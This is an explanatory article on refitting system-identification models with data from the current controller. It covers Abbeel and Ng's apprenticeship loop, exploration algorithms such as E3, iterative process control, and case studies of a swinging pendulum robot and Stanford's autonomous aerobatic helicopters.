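# Refitting models on data gathered by the current controller: practice and guarantees in control

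## What the refitting loop is and why one round of data is not enough

Control engineers usually design a controller from a model that estimates how the machine's next state depends on its current state and the controller's action. Building such a model from recorded data is called system identification. Engineers often repeat this process in a refitting loop, in which they fit a model, design a controller from it, run that controller on the real machine, and refit the model with the data from the run.

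A radio-controlled car gives a simple case of what sets the cycle going. A designer has a model of the car and computes a controller that holds the simulated car to a planned path. On the floor, the real car drifts off. *Iterative Learning Control*, in the course notes *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, retells such a case from work by Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, in which the threading of a carpet was enough to push the car off its path. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe what designers commonly do next: they adjust the simulator, usually by hand, until it correctly predicts the failure, and then look for a new controller. Abbeel and Ng replace the hand adjustment with refitting, which gives the loop in its standard form:

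1. A teacher, such as a human pilot, performs the task, and the engineer records the states and actions.
2. The engineer fits a model to all the data recorded so far.
3. The engineer computes a controller that is best, or nearly best, for that model.
4. The engineer runs the controller on the real system. If it does well enough (for Abbeel and Ng, about as well as the teacher), the loop stops. If not, the new data join the old and the loop returns to step 2.

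### Terms and formulas

The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. For the car, this is roughly its position, heading and speed. The *action* is what the controller sets, here steering and throttle. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that gives the action for each state. A *trial* is one run of a policy on the real system, with states and actions recorded. A *cost* is a number to keep small at each step, such as the squared distance from the path. A *reward* is a number to make large, such as a cost with its sign flipped.

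A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these together under one assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with chance involved. Abbeel and Ng write it as a list $(S, A, T, H, D, R)$ of states, actions, transition probabilities, number of steps, starting distribution and reward function. The value of a policy $\pi$ in the MDP $M$ is its expected total reward,

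$$U_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi, M\right).$$

For example, suppose a car can be left of, on, or right of its line. It moves one place in the chosen direction nine times in ten and receives a reward of 1 for each step on the line. Abbeel and Ng treat everything in the list as given except the dynamics, $T$, which must be learned from data. The states and actions are physical facts about the machine, and the task fixes the reward.

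The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the special case that control engineers can solve exactly. The state $x$ and action $u$ are vectors of real numbers, with

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \xi_t, \qquad \text{cost} = x^\top Q x + u^\top R u,$$

where $\xi_t$ is optional random noise and $R$ is now a matrix that prices effort. The best policy is a linear feedback, $u = Kx$, and a standard recursion computes $K$ from the four matrices. For a one-line example, let $x$ be the car's sideways distance from the path, let steering shift it directly, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and let the cost be $x^2 + u^2$. The best policy is then $u = -0.618x$.

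Step 3 of the loop treats the fitted model as exactly true, which is called *certainty equivalence*. The LQR example shows how this can go wrong. In simulation, the policy $u = -0.618x$ shrinks the car's distance from the path to 38% of its previous value at every step. Suppose the real steering is four times as strong as in the model, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + 4u_t$. The same policy then multiplies $x$ by $1 - 4 \times 0.618 = -1.47$, so at every step the car crosses the path and ends up 47% farther from it on the other side.

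One failed trial is enough to correct this model. If only the steering strength is in doubt and noise is ignored, the engineer can find the factor-of-four error from a single recorded step. The redesigned policy, $u = -0.236x$, then removes about 94% of the distance in one step. This case is easy because the error is the same everywhere, so data from anywhere will correct it.

*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a commentary on Abbeel and Ng's paper, raises a more general concern about step 3. Computing an approximate policy for an approximate model is a double approximation, which learning methods are normally designed to avoid, and the commentary asks whether fitting and design could be combined into one step. Abbeel and Ng's loop keeps them separate and relies on the next trial to reveal the resulting errors.

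### The model is accurate where the old policy went

Cases are harder when the data make a model accurate in some places but leave it wrong in others. *Model-Based RL* (Mao, Dong et al., 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A policy chooses left or right twice. Going left twice gives a reward of 1, while going right twice or right then left gives 0.

The first policy goes right twice. A model fitted to that trial correctly predicts a reward of 0 for that route, but the data don't constrain its prediction for going right then left, which may well be 1. In that case, the best policy for this model goes right then left, and earns 0. Suppose the engineer now refits using only the latest trial. The new model correctly predicts 0 for right then left, but its prediction for going right twice is now unconstrained. If that prediction is 1, the next policy goes right twice again. The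 loop can alternate between these two models forever, although each fits its own data perfectly.

Pooling the data from all trials stops the swinging, because the model then predicts 0 for both routes, but pooling does not find the good route. No trial has gone left, and if the model happens to predict 0 there too, nothing in the model favors a policy that goes left. A demonstration by an expert who goes left twice supplies the missing data. The demonstration alone would not be enough either, because a model fitted only to the expert's route could overestimate the routes on the right.

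The loop corrects the model where it is too optimistic, because the next policy visits those regions and the trial provides data from them. Where the model is too pessimistic, policies avoid the region, so the error can persist through any number of rounds. This is much of the reason for starting from a demonstration.

A policy's *state distribution* is how often it visits each state and action. Fitting makes the model accurate on the distribution of the policy that gathered the data, but the design step then produces a different policy with a different distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter model fitted to an expert's flights. The samples lie close to the desired trajectory, and the learned policy ends up in regions where the model is bad. They also explain that if the data rarely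 cover some region, the model can badly underestimate the cost of being there, and a policy that minimizes predicted cost will then steer toward that region. Low error on the recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the controller will work.

One round is sometimes enough. Thakkar points out in *ESE 6510 Notes* that system identification in classical robotics essentially works by fitting once and designing once, and that this is effective when the engineer writes down the right physics and leaves only a few parameters to fit. The steering example was such a case. The problem is worse with more flexible models, such as neural networks, which can be confidently wrong where there is no data.

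### Three ways to get the missing data

The engineer can drive the machine with varied inputs, chosen without regard to its state, until the data cover everything it can do. Control textbooks discuss this under open-loop identification and persistent excitation. Ross and Bagnell object that the guarantees for such methods assume the true system lies in the model class, the set of models the fitting procedure can choose from. If it does, enough excitation eventually identifies the correct model, which works for any policy. If it doesn't, the fitted model has errors even with unlimited data, and broad coverage does not keep those errors away from the states the controller will use. Coverage also takes more data as the number of states and actions grows.

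**Deliberate exploration** means that the learner tracks which states it has too little data on and visits them on purpose. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the standard algorithm of this kind, E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"). In an unfamiliar state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits the state counts as *known*, meaning that its estimated transition probabilities and payoffs are close to the true ones. E3 then builds a partial model that keeps the known states and merges all others into one extra state with no exit. From a known state, it computes one policy that earns the most within the known states and another that is most likely to reach the extra state. If the first policy is nearly as good as the best possible policy, E3 runs it; otherwise, it runs the second.

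Kearns and Singh prove that one of the two is always worth running. Suppose the best policy overall earns at least $\alpha$ more than any policy confined to the known part. It can earn the difference only on paths that leave the known part, and no path earns more than a maximum $G$, so it must leave with probability at least $\alpha/G$. The learner can find a policy that leaves with at least that probability. Every departure adds data about an unfamiliar state, and since there are finitely many states, the process ends after a number of steps polynomial in their number. This is a strong result because it needs no teacher, but the number of steps can still be large. The number of visits that the proof requires before a state counts as known grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by sixteen.

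*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) places E3 and the later R-MAX in a family of algorithms with polynomial guarantees. R-MAX uses a reward scheme that favours the unknown instead of explicitly switching between exploring and exploiting, but Abbeel and Ng note that it still tends to produce exploration policies in its early stages.

Abbeel and Ng think the whole family of methods is impractical for many real machines. E3 would have to fly a helicopter into poorly modelled parts of the state space, including parts where it would crash, and in a chemical plant the same behaviour could cause an explosion. The first crash in their own helicopter work happened during exploration, when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. Since the pilot was exploring by hand, without E3,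 the crash is at least as strong evidence against exciting the system everywhere as it is against E3.

The mathematics of E3 has a corresponding weakness. Kearns and Singh's main proof assumes that the long-run behaviour of every policy is independent of where it starts. A helicopter that can crash violates this assumption, because once wrecked it stays wrecked. Kearns and Singh extend the result to systems without this property, but only by redefining the best performance that a learner can expect.

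**In the refitting loop, the engineer tests the current best controller and refits the model using data from its failures.** Every trial after the teacher's demonstration runs the policy that looks best under the current model, with no separate exploration. When such a policy fails, the model had wrongly predicted success, so the trial must have passed through states where the model is inaccurate, and the engineer now has data on those states. Abbeel and Ng use this to prove that, with high probability, the loop ends in a policy about as good as the teacher's.

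Abbeel and Ng also give two practical arguments for giving up exploration. First, policies designed to perform the task tend to be gentler than policies designed to explore. Of the many dozens they had flown, none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth the way the pilot did before the crash. Second, a client who pays for each experiment will more readily accept a best attempt at the task than a long series of runs made only to collect data. The first argument reports one research programme's experience and is not a safety guarantee. A policy that is optimal for a wrong model can still act violently, as in the steering example. Giving up exploration also limits what Abbeel and Ng can guarantee, which is that the policy will match the teacher, not that it will be optimal.

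### Two origins

The loop originated in robotics and process control at about the same time. In robotics, Atkeson and Schaal's *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997) describes an anthropomorphic arm that learned to swing up a pendulum after watching a demonstration. The robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model from its own repeated attempts, and a planner used both to compute the policy. Replaying the demonstrated motion was not enough for the task.

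Process engineers usually started with a plant already running under a controller that somebody wanted to improve. Gevers (2000), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, explains why identifying the plant once was not enough. Such plants are very complex, and a controller computed from a model is about as complex as the model, so anyone who wants a simple controller needs a simple and therefore inexact model. An inexact model can still give excellent control if its errors fall where they do no harm. In Gevers's example, the model must be very accurate around the crossover frequency of the finished control loop (roughly, the frequency above which feedback stops having much effect), but its steady-state error can be huge. However, that crossover frequency depends on the controller, which the engineer has to design from the model.

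Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) found that, for two common design criteria, the best controller to run while gathering identification data is the ideal controller, which the data are needed to design. Since that controller isn't available yet, the feasible substitute is to iterate. Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995) recount that Skelton and then Schrama had argued that joint identification and control design requires iteration. In the schemes that followed, each identification step used *closed-loop data*, recorded while the previous controller was operating the real plant.

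Industry took this up within months. Gevers reports that the first few iterations brought large improvements and later ones very minor improvements, and that divergence typically appeared only when engineers kept iterating. He also reports that the schemes do not in general converge to the lowest achievable cost. The process engineers' basic scheme refits on data from the latest controller, whereas Abbeel and Ng keep the data from every round. This difference between the two traditions looks important in light of the left-right example.

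Ross and Bagnell drew attention back to the practice in 2012 by contrasting it with the textbook approach. They write that engineers collect a first batch of data, fit a model, obtain a controller and test it. If the controller performs poorly, the engineers collect more data from different sampling distributions to improve the model where needed, and repeat until the controller is good enough. Ross and Bagnell cite Atkeson and Schaal, and Abbeel and Ng, as examples. They present their own method as an algorithm based on this practice, with guarantees that hold even when no model in the class is exact. By the time Vemula, Song and colleagues published *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* in 2023, the loop had become the general template for model-based reinforcement learning, which computes policies from learned models.

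### Other uses of a demonstration

Demonstrations are also used in two other methods that are easy to confuse with the refitting loop. The first copies the expert by fitting a policy directly, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as outputs. This needs neither a model nor a reward. Abbeel and Ng grant that it has succeeded in a variety of applications, but say that it may require a careful choice of the form of the policy and that it generally lacks strong performance guarantees. Copying also has its own mismatch problem. The second method, DAgger, corrects that problem and, like the refitting loop, pools data over successive rounds. Ross and Bagnell adapted their method from it. DAgger fits a policy to predict what the expert would do, while a refitting loop fits a model to predict what the machine will do, including in response to actions that no expert would choose.

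The other method infers the expert's reward. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng used demonstrations to avoid having to write down a reward function, and assumed that the dynamics were known. In their 2005 loop, the reward is given and the demonstrations are used to learn the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng remark that even bad demonstrations suffice for their proof if they visit the good parts of the state space, though such demonstrations would be useless to a method that copies them. Atkeson and Schaal did some of both, taking their robot's reward from the demonstration and its model from practice.

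## Two cases followed trial by trial: a pendulum and a helicopter

In the simpler case, the robot arm in *Robot learning from demonstration* had to swing up a pendulum. Replaying the human's motion was not enough, so the robot had to learn from its own attempts. Even small errors in the model can spoil a trial, because the pendulum stops short of the top if the plan puts in slightly too little energy and swings past it if the plan puts in too much.

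### A pendulum and a model with the wrong form

A parametric model has a fixed formula with a few unknown numbers. For a pendulum on a moving hand, a simple one predicts the pendulum's speed one time step ahead:

$$\dot\theta_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_1)\,\dot\theta_k + \alpha_2\left(\sin\theta_k + \frac{\ddot x_k \cos\theta_k}{g}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the pendulum's angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is its speed of rotation, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $\ddot x$ is the sideways acceleration of the hand, which is the action. The only unknowns are the damping $\alpha_1$ and the gain $\alpha_2$. The damping is the fraction of its speed that the pendulum loses to friction in each step. The gain sets how strongly gravity and the hand change the speed in each step, and it is larger for a shorter pendulum. The rest of the formula is the textbook mechanics of a pendulum on a moving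 pivot. Since the formula is linear in $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and the robot records everything they multiply, linear regression on a single trial gives both.

Refitting works well here as long as the formula has the right form. Suppose the hinge has dry friction, which slows a pendulum by about the same amount at any speed, but the formula assumes a loss proportional to speed. If the real loss is 0.02 radians per second in each step, and the pendulum spends half its steps at a speed of 1 radian per second and half at 3, least squares gives a damping of 0.008. The model then predicts a loss of 0.008 at the lower speed, which is too small, and 0.024 at the higher speed, which is too large. The simulated pendulum reaches each point of its swing at a slightly different moment from the real one, so a plan computed from the model moves the hand at the wrong times.

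If the next trial passes through the same speeds, the refit gives 0.008 again. The same model then leads to the same plan and similar data, so the loop stalls. The model has a structural error, meaning that its formula has the wrong form and no choice of parameters can make it right.

Atkeson and Schaal added to the planner a second kind of learning that works directly at the task level, without a model. They found it useful when the model has structural errors or learns slowly. In the dry-friction example, a similar but simple correction would be to plan with several damping values in turn and keep the one whose plan works on the real pendulum.

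Changing the friction to that value only makes up for the wrong form of the formula. It doesn't give a better measurement of the friction. Least squares already picks the value with the smallest squared error on the recorded data, so any other value predicts those data worse.

A structural error also complicates the case for pooling data, which helped in the left-right example. Suppose the pendulum moved only at 1 radian per second in an early failed trial. Pooling that trial with an equally long full swing gives a damping of 0.01, although 0.008 fits the full swing best. Pooling is clearly right when one model in the class can fit all the data, but when none can, data from a motion the robot will never repeat still influence the fit.

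Direct correction is easiest when a plan can fail in only a few ways and a failed trial has minor consequences. A pendulum that swings past the top does no harm, and the engineer can soon try again. Other machines may meet neither condition.

The robot in the 1997 experiment could also avoid relying on a fixed formula that might be wrong by learning and using a nonparametric model, which predicts from nearby recorded data. *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) developed the combination of a crude model and direct correction into a separate method, which reached near-optimal performance on real systems after a few trials.

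### A helicopter model that works upside down

A model helicopter is much harder to describe than a pendulum, and a failed trial can destroy it. Its state has twelve dimensions, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Of its four controls, two tilt the main rotor's thrust forwards, backwards or sideways, and one turns the tail. The fourth, called the collective, sets the amount of thrust by changing the pitch of all the main rotor's blades together. Negative collective reverses the thrust, which lets an aerobatic helicopter fly upside down.

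The Stanford group's main decision was what the model should predict. *Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters*, by Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng, starts from a weakness in the linear models that were standard in the industry. Those models predict how each component of velocity changes along axes fixed to the helicopter (forwards, sideways, down). If a helicopter flying forwards suddenly turns its nose to the side, inertia keeps it travelling in the old direction, so forward velocity becomes sideways velocity although no force has acted. This effect depends jointly on the speed and the turning rate, so a linear model can't represent it, however much data the engineer collects.

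Their remedy is to learn only the accelerations and to leave the rest to known physics. If $v_t$ is the velocity along the helicopter's own axes and $a_t$ the predicted acceleration, then

$$v_{t+1} = R(\omega_t)\,(v_t + a_t\,\Delta t),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $R(\omega_t)$ is the rotation that takes the old axes to the new ones, given the rotation rate $\omega_t$. The rotation accounts for the sideslip exactly, so the data don't have to teach it.

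This choice has a second benefit, which turned out to matter more for aerobatics. Once the model subtracts gravity, the remaining forces on the helicopter don't depend on where it is or which way up it is. The equation for acceleration along the helicopter's downward axis shows how this works. Leaving out noise and a term for the extra lift that a rotor gains at speed, it is

$$\ddot z = A_z \dot z + g_z + C_4 u_4 + D_4,$$

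where $u_4$ is the collective, $g_z$ is the part of gravity that acts along the axis, and $A_z$, $C_4$ and $D_4$ are numbers to fit. In an upright hover $g_z$ is $+9.81$ m/s², so the rotor terms $C_4 u_4 + D_4$ must come to $-9.81$. In an inverted hover $g_z$ is $-9.81$ and they must come to $+9.81$. The three fitted numbers are the same in both cases. An engineer can therefore estimate them from upright flight and make a reasonable attempt at flying upside down, although Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, expected such a model to be relatively inaccurate in aerobatics.

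Abbeel and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on separate test flights, using each to predict two seconds ahead. The best acceleration model was significantly more accurate than any linear one. Most of the advantage came from a helicopter whose data covered varied maneuvers, such as flying in a circle. A second helicopter had stayed mostly near hover, where a linear model is a fair approximation.

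### The first aerobatic flights

In 2006, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a model of this kind to fly four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before (*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*). In the flip and the roll, the helicopter repeatedly turns all the way over around one axis, without pausing and while staying roughly in place. In the two funnels, it flies sideways around a circle with its tail or its nose pointing at the centre, leaning steeply enough for the rotor's thrust to hold it in the turn.

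The model had 18 coefficients in six equations, one for each direction of acceleration and each axis of rotation. The group chose which terms to include by checking how well different versions simulated two seconds of flight, and then fitted the coefficients by linear regression. They also tried adding two effects that had improved models of other helicopters, the flapping of the rotor blades and the way rotation about one axis affects rotation about another. Neither improved the simulation, so they left both out.

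For the flips and rolls, the group fitted its model to only five minutes of frequency sweeps, in which the pilot moves each of the four controls back and forth at varying rates. The pilot flew them all upright because the helicopter's sensors were much less accurate upside down. This model was good enough, and the group never refitted it for these manoeuvres.

The result is impressive, but it isn't really evidence for the refitting loop, because no data from trials of a designed controller were used to refit the model. The sweeps are deliberate excitation of the kind that textbooks recommend, and they resemble the stick movements that had destroyed a rotor head in the same research programme. The flips and rolls do support the choice of model. With gravity and inertia built in, a model fitted to data from one region of the state space was accurate enough for a controller that spent half its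 time in another.

The first flip controller could flip indefinitely in simulation but oscillated in real flight. The group fixed this by increasing the penalty on abrupt changes to the controls, and left the model unchanged. The direct learning that helped with the pendulum was also a correction made outside the model fit.

For the funnels, the group fit the first model to the same sweeps and, this time, to flights in which the pilot demonstrated the maneuver. The first controllers still did not perform as well as those for the flips and rolls, so the group needed two passes through the refitting loop.

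In the final tail-in funnel, the helicopter flew twelve circuits at 5.3 m/s around a circle with a radius of 5 m. Its root-mean-square (RMS) error, an average that gives large errors more weight, was 1.5 m in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. Abbeel and colleagues don't report the error before refitting, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the two extra rounds. Adding a cost term for accumulated heading error also helped. Without it, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely.

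The same paper reports that the loop had never needed more than three iterations in practice, far fewer than the polynomial bound guaranteed by the theory. This is probably because the engineers left little to learn through iteration. A model with 18 coefficients and the right physics needs far less data than a table of transition probabilities for every state, and the pilot had already covered most of the relevant flight conditions.

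### The airshow

Harder aerobatics needed more than five minutes of sweeps and one global model. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng report that their model's vertical acceleration could be wrong by up to 3g in some manoeuvres. An error that large makes the predicted vertical speed wrong by about 3 m/s after a tenth of a second.

They thought a more complex formula might have removed some of this error, but that the main fault was in how the model defined the state. It treated the helicopter as a rigid body with a position, an orientation, velocities and a rotor speed. This left out the large body of air that a helicopter sets moving, which affects the rotor's lift, and the bending of the blades. Two helicopters with the same recorded state can therefore accelerate differently if their earlier motion was different. This violates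 the assumption behind the Markov decision process, and more data for the same model would not have fixed the problem.

The airflow is hard to measure, so the group found a substitute for it. In a fixed sequence of manoeuvres, a helicopter that has reached the top of its second loop has always arrived there in about the same way, and the air around it should be in about the same condition. Knowing how far the helicopter has got through the sequence is then often enough to predict the next state well. The group replaced the single model with a series of local models, one for each moment of the airshow. They proceeded as follows:

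1. The pilot flew for 20 minutes with sudden inputs on each control stick, and the group fitted a rough baseline model. This step served for every manoeuvre and needed no repeating.
2. The pilot flew the airshow about ten times. The group usually kept about five of the better flights.
3. An algorithm stretched and compressed the recorded flights in time until they lined up, and estimated the flight that the pilot had been trying to make. This became the target.
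4. The group fitted a local model for each moment $t$. All the aligned data entered the fit, but a data point from moment $t'$ had the weight $\exp(-(t-t')^2/\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma$ between one and two seconds.
5. The group computed a controller for these models and flew it. If the flight was not good enough, they added its data, refitted the local models and computed a new controller.

With $\sigma$ at one second, a data point one second away from $t$ gets 37% of the weight of a point at $t$, and one two seconds away gets 2%. Each local model is therefore fitted mostly to a short stretch of one manoeuvre, where the states and controls vary together in only a few ways, so regression can't separate all of their effects. The group dealt with this by pulling each local model towards the baseline model, which was fitted to data with more excitation.

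The alignment in step 3 is essential because no pilot flies a sequence twice at exactly the same pace. Before alignment, the recordings showed signs of errors of 1g to 2g somewhere in the first 40 seconds of the airshow. Alignment made the size and timing of each error clear, so the local models could correct for them.

The helicopter's RMS position error was 3.29 m on its first autonomous airshow. Refitting the model with data from the autonomous flights reduced the error by 47%, to 1.75 m. This is the clearest measurement of the effect of refitting among the flights described here, because Coates and colleagues report the error before and after. They don't state how many flights the improvement took.

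They do explain why the added flights were so useful. The computer flies the sequence much more consistently than a person, so each autonomous flight gives new data close to the target trajectory, where the next controller will fly. The pilot's demonstrations scatter more widely around that trajectory.

Abbeel and colleagues could refit the model to a flight's data and build a new controller in seconds, so they could complete several rounds on one tank of fuel, which lasted about eight minutes. They refit only the dynamics because recomputing the target trajectory as well would have taken several minutes between flights. They accepted that the helicopter might not be able to follow the old target exactly under the new model. They also used the loop to correct for wind and for modest changes in the aircraft.

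### Where refitting was not the remedy

The later flights include several problems that the group solved by other means. One was the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down clock pendulum. With a target trajectory written by hand, the tic-toc failed repeatedly. With a target inferred from demonstrations, together with local models, it succeeded on the first attempt, before the group could use any autonomous flight data to improve the model. The same two changes reduced the spread in position during rolls from about 4.6 m to about 2.3 m. Since the target and the model changed together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects, but hand-written targets often specified motions the helicopter could not perform, a defect that no improvement in the model could fix.

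Another problem was landing with the engine off, which pilots call auto-rotation. Air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning during the descent, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just above the ground. In powered flight a governor holds the rotor speed nearly constant, so the model can leave it out, but in auto-rotation a safe landing depends on rotor speed. The group could measure this missing part of the state, so they fitted a sensor to the rotor shaft, added rotor speed to the state, and wrote an equation for it. The helicopter then made 25 landings without damage.

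The new equations also made it safer to gather data. Large control movements are dangerous in auto-rotation because they slow the rotor. Because the equations include rotor speed, most of their coefficients are the same with the engine on or off, so the pilot could make the large movements under power and only gentle ones during the descent.

The standard approach failed on a manoeuvre called chaos, in which a helicopter flips over repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis at around 300 degrees per second. At that rate of spin, the helicopter's behaviour was too nonlinear and unpredictable for the controllers used elsewhere. The group solved this by redesigning the controller to steer only the plane of the rotor and treat the spin separately.

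### The cases side by side

| | Pendulum, 1997 | Flips and rolls, 2006 | Funnels, 2006 | Airshow, 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the first model | The robot's own attempts at the task | 5 minutes of upright frequency sweeps | The same sweeps and the pilot's funnels | 20 minutes of general flight and about 5 good demonstrations |
| What was refitted | The model of the task | Nothing | The global flight model | Local models along the target trajectory |
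| Rounds after the first design | Repeated attempts, with direct learning alongside the model | None | 2 | Number not stated; error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m |
| What limited performance | Structural modelling errors and slow model learning | A hand-written target and a single global model | Wind and remaining model error | Airflow and other effects missing from the state |

The airshow's models were also inexact, yet refitting them nearly halved the error, probably because the refit had more freedom than the pendulum's. In the two-number pendulum formula, one damping value covers the whole swing, so a correction that suits one part of the motion applies to all of it. Refitting the airshow's local models could correct the error at the top of a loop without affecting the prediction for a roll ten seconds later. However, these models are valid only near one trajectory, so a new airshow needs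 new demonstrations, or at least a library of manoeuvres to assemble it from.

The dry-friction example suggests that if new data barely change the fitted parameters and the controller still fails, more data of the same kind are unlikely to help. The fault is more likely to lie in the form of the model, the choice of state variables, the target or the cost function, which refitting the parameters does not change.

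The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved in 2005 assumes that some setting of the parameters makes the model exactly right. In their 2010 paper, Abbeel and colleagues call this highly unlikely to hold for their helicopter, but report that the procedure still worked very well. Their flights therefore show that the loop can succeed outside the conditions of the proof. The group did not include a control, such as a second helicopter whose model was refitted on the same amount of extra data from the pilot, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from flying the current controller and how much from having more data. Ross and Bagnell later studied this question on a simulated helicopter.

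## Choosing the data: demonstrations first, then what each test adds

The Stanford group fitted several of its helicopter models to both stick sweeps and pilot demonstrations. The two complement each other, since sweeps separate the effects of the controls and demonstrations reach the states that matter for the task. An engineer with a new machine usually has four sources of first data:

| Source | What it covers | What it misses |
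|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | The states a good controller will visit, including some that are hard to reach | Recovery from mistakes, and the separate effects of controls that the expert always moves together |
| Frequency sweeps | The response to each control at many frequencies, around one operating condition | States far from that condition |
| Random inputs | In a linear system, every direction of the state | States that only a planned sequence of actions can reach |
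| An existing controller | Normal operation, at almost no extra cost | Whatever the controller prevents, and much of the excitation, because the state largely fixes the action |

A multisine, a common relative of the frequency sweep, is a sum of sine waves at several frequencies. *NanoBench* (2026), a collection of flights by a very small quadrotor, includes a 60-second multisine with 15 frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The signal fades in and out over two seconds to avoid a sudden jump at either end. If a machine has several controls, the engineer can make their signals uncorrelated so that regression can separate their effects. *System Identification of an Octocopter in Hover using Full-Harmonic Orthogonal Multisine Inputs* (2026) does this for a drone with eight rotors.

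The path a test follows matters as well as the frequencies it contains. In the *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025), a square flight mainly excites roll and pitch separately, while a flight that drives all three position axes with sine waves keeps exciting both translation and rotation.

Random inputs are easy to produce, but they can fail on a nonlinear system. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) gives an example with a single state variable $x$. The dynamics are linear except at ten narrow bumps, each 0.2 wide, where an extra force acts. The task is to hold $x$ at the centre of one bump. Random inputs almost never bring $x$ there, so the learner gets almost no data on the force it needs to know.

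### What a demonstration speeds up

Schaal (1997), in *Learning From Demonstration*, compared several things a learner can take from a demonstration, including the policy (by regression from the recorded states to the recorded actions), the model, and the value function (the total future reward to expect from each state).

He started with a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the learner has to swing it back and forth to build momentum. A teacher supplied five successful swing-ups. Each trial lasted 60 seconds, and a good one kept the pendulum in the upper half of its circle for more than 45 seconds.

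One learner improved its value function from real trials only. Fitting its model to the demonstrations in advance did not help, because the value function took far longer to learn than the model. Starting from the teacher's policy helped at first, since the learner could pump the pendulum up immediately, but it then needed as long to learn to balance the pendulum as a learner without a demonstration.

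Schaal then let the learner practise in its own model, with five simulated trials after each real one. With this practice, the demonstrations made a large difference, and the learner could swing up and balance after two or three real trials. Fitting the model to the same demonstrations had barely helped when the learner didn't plan with the model. This supports the refitting loop, which always plans with the model.

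Balancing a pole on a cart is an easier problem, because it is nearly linear while the pole stays close to upright. In simulation, every method benefited from a 30-second demonstration. One method took its first policy from the demonstration and became practically optimal after about 120 seconds, without dropping the pole. Unlike the model-based method, it needed a first policy that already kept the pole up.

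This difference mattered on a real robot arm. The cameras added a delay of about 120 milliseconds, and people balance a pole partly by using information missing from the recorded state. Regression on their actions could therefore easily produce a policy that dropped the pole. Schaal judged that the model of the pole was the most trustworthy thing to learn from the demonstration.

The arm did not execute commands exactly, and Schaal could not learn a reliable model with the commanded acceleration as the action. He instead used the acceleration measured with the cameras. Engineers should likewise record both the controller's commands and what the machine actually did.

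Without a demonstration, the robot needed about 10 to 20 trials before it could reliably balance the pole for more than a minute, but after a 30-second demonstration it needed only one. This held for many different poles and for demonstrations by whoever was in the laboratory. These results are good evidence that a demonstration saves trials on a nearly linear task, where half a minute of data covers most of the situations the controller will encounter.

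### Why a bad demonstration can be enough

Abbeel and Ng's proof allows bad demonstrations that visit good parts of the state space, because it only requires the initial model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are also enough.

Such a model is enough because the design step compares policies inside it. Suppose the model correctly predicts that some good policy would earn 100, whether or not anyone has flown that policy from start to finish. The model's best policy must then have a predicted reward of at least 100. If it earns only 60 on the real machine, the trial has exposed an error in the model that the next refit can correct.

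Suppose a person tries to swing up a pendulum and sends it past the top every time. The recordings still show how the pendulum moves near the top at several speeds, so a model fitted to them can predict what a gentler push would do.

This approach has two limitations. The data must include the right actions as well as the right states, though these can be spread over several failed attempts. The standard loop also stops once its controller does about as well as the teacher, so an engineer with a bad teacher needs a target from another source.

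### What to do with old data

After a trial, the engineer has to decide how much the older data should count. One formula covers the choices:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\lVert x_{i+1} - f(x_i,u_i;\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its parameters, and $w_i$ the weight of the $i$-th recorded step. Pooling gives every step a weight of 1, while keeping only the latest trial gives all older steps a weight of 0. Weights between 0 and 1 reflect how relevant each step is.

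**If the model class contains the true system and the system doesn't change, it makes sense to pool all the data.** Every step, including those from failed trials, then carries information about the same true parameters. With four equally informative trials, pooling gives half the standard error of using only the last trial.

If no model in the class is exact, data from one motion can spoil the fit for another, as the dry-friction example showed. Abbeel and Ng's proof requires the model to stay accurate for the teacher's policy as data from later trials come in. A table of transition probabilities meets this requirement easily because each state and action has its own entry, but an inexact formula with a few shared parameters may not.

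The engineer should then give more weight to states that the next controller is likely to visit, as the helicopter group did with its local models. If the engineer drops the demonstrations altogether, the loop may swing between two models, as in the left-right example. Ross and Bagnell draw half the data from the exploration distribution and half from the policies, which gives them a guarantee for inexact models.

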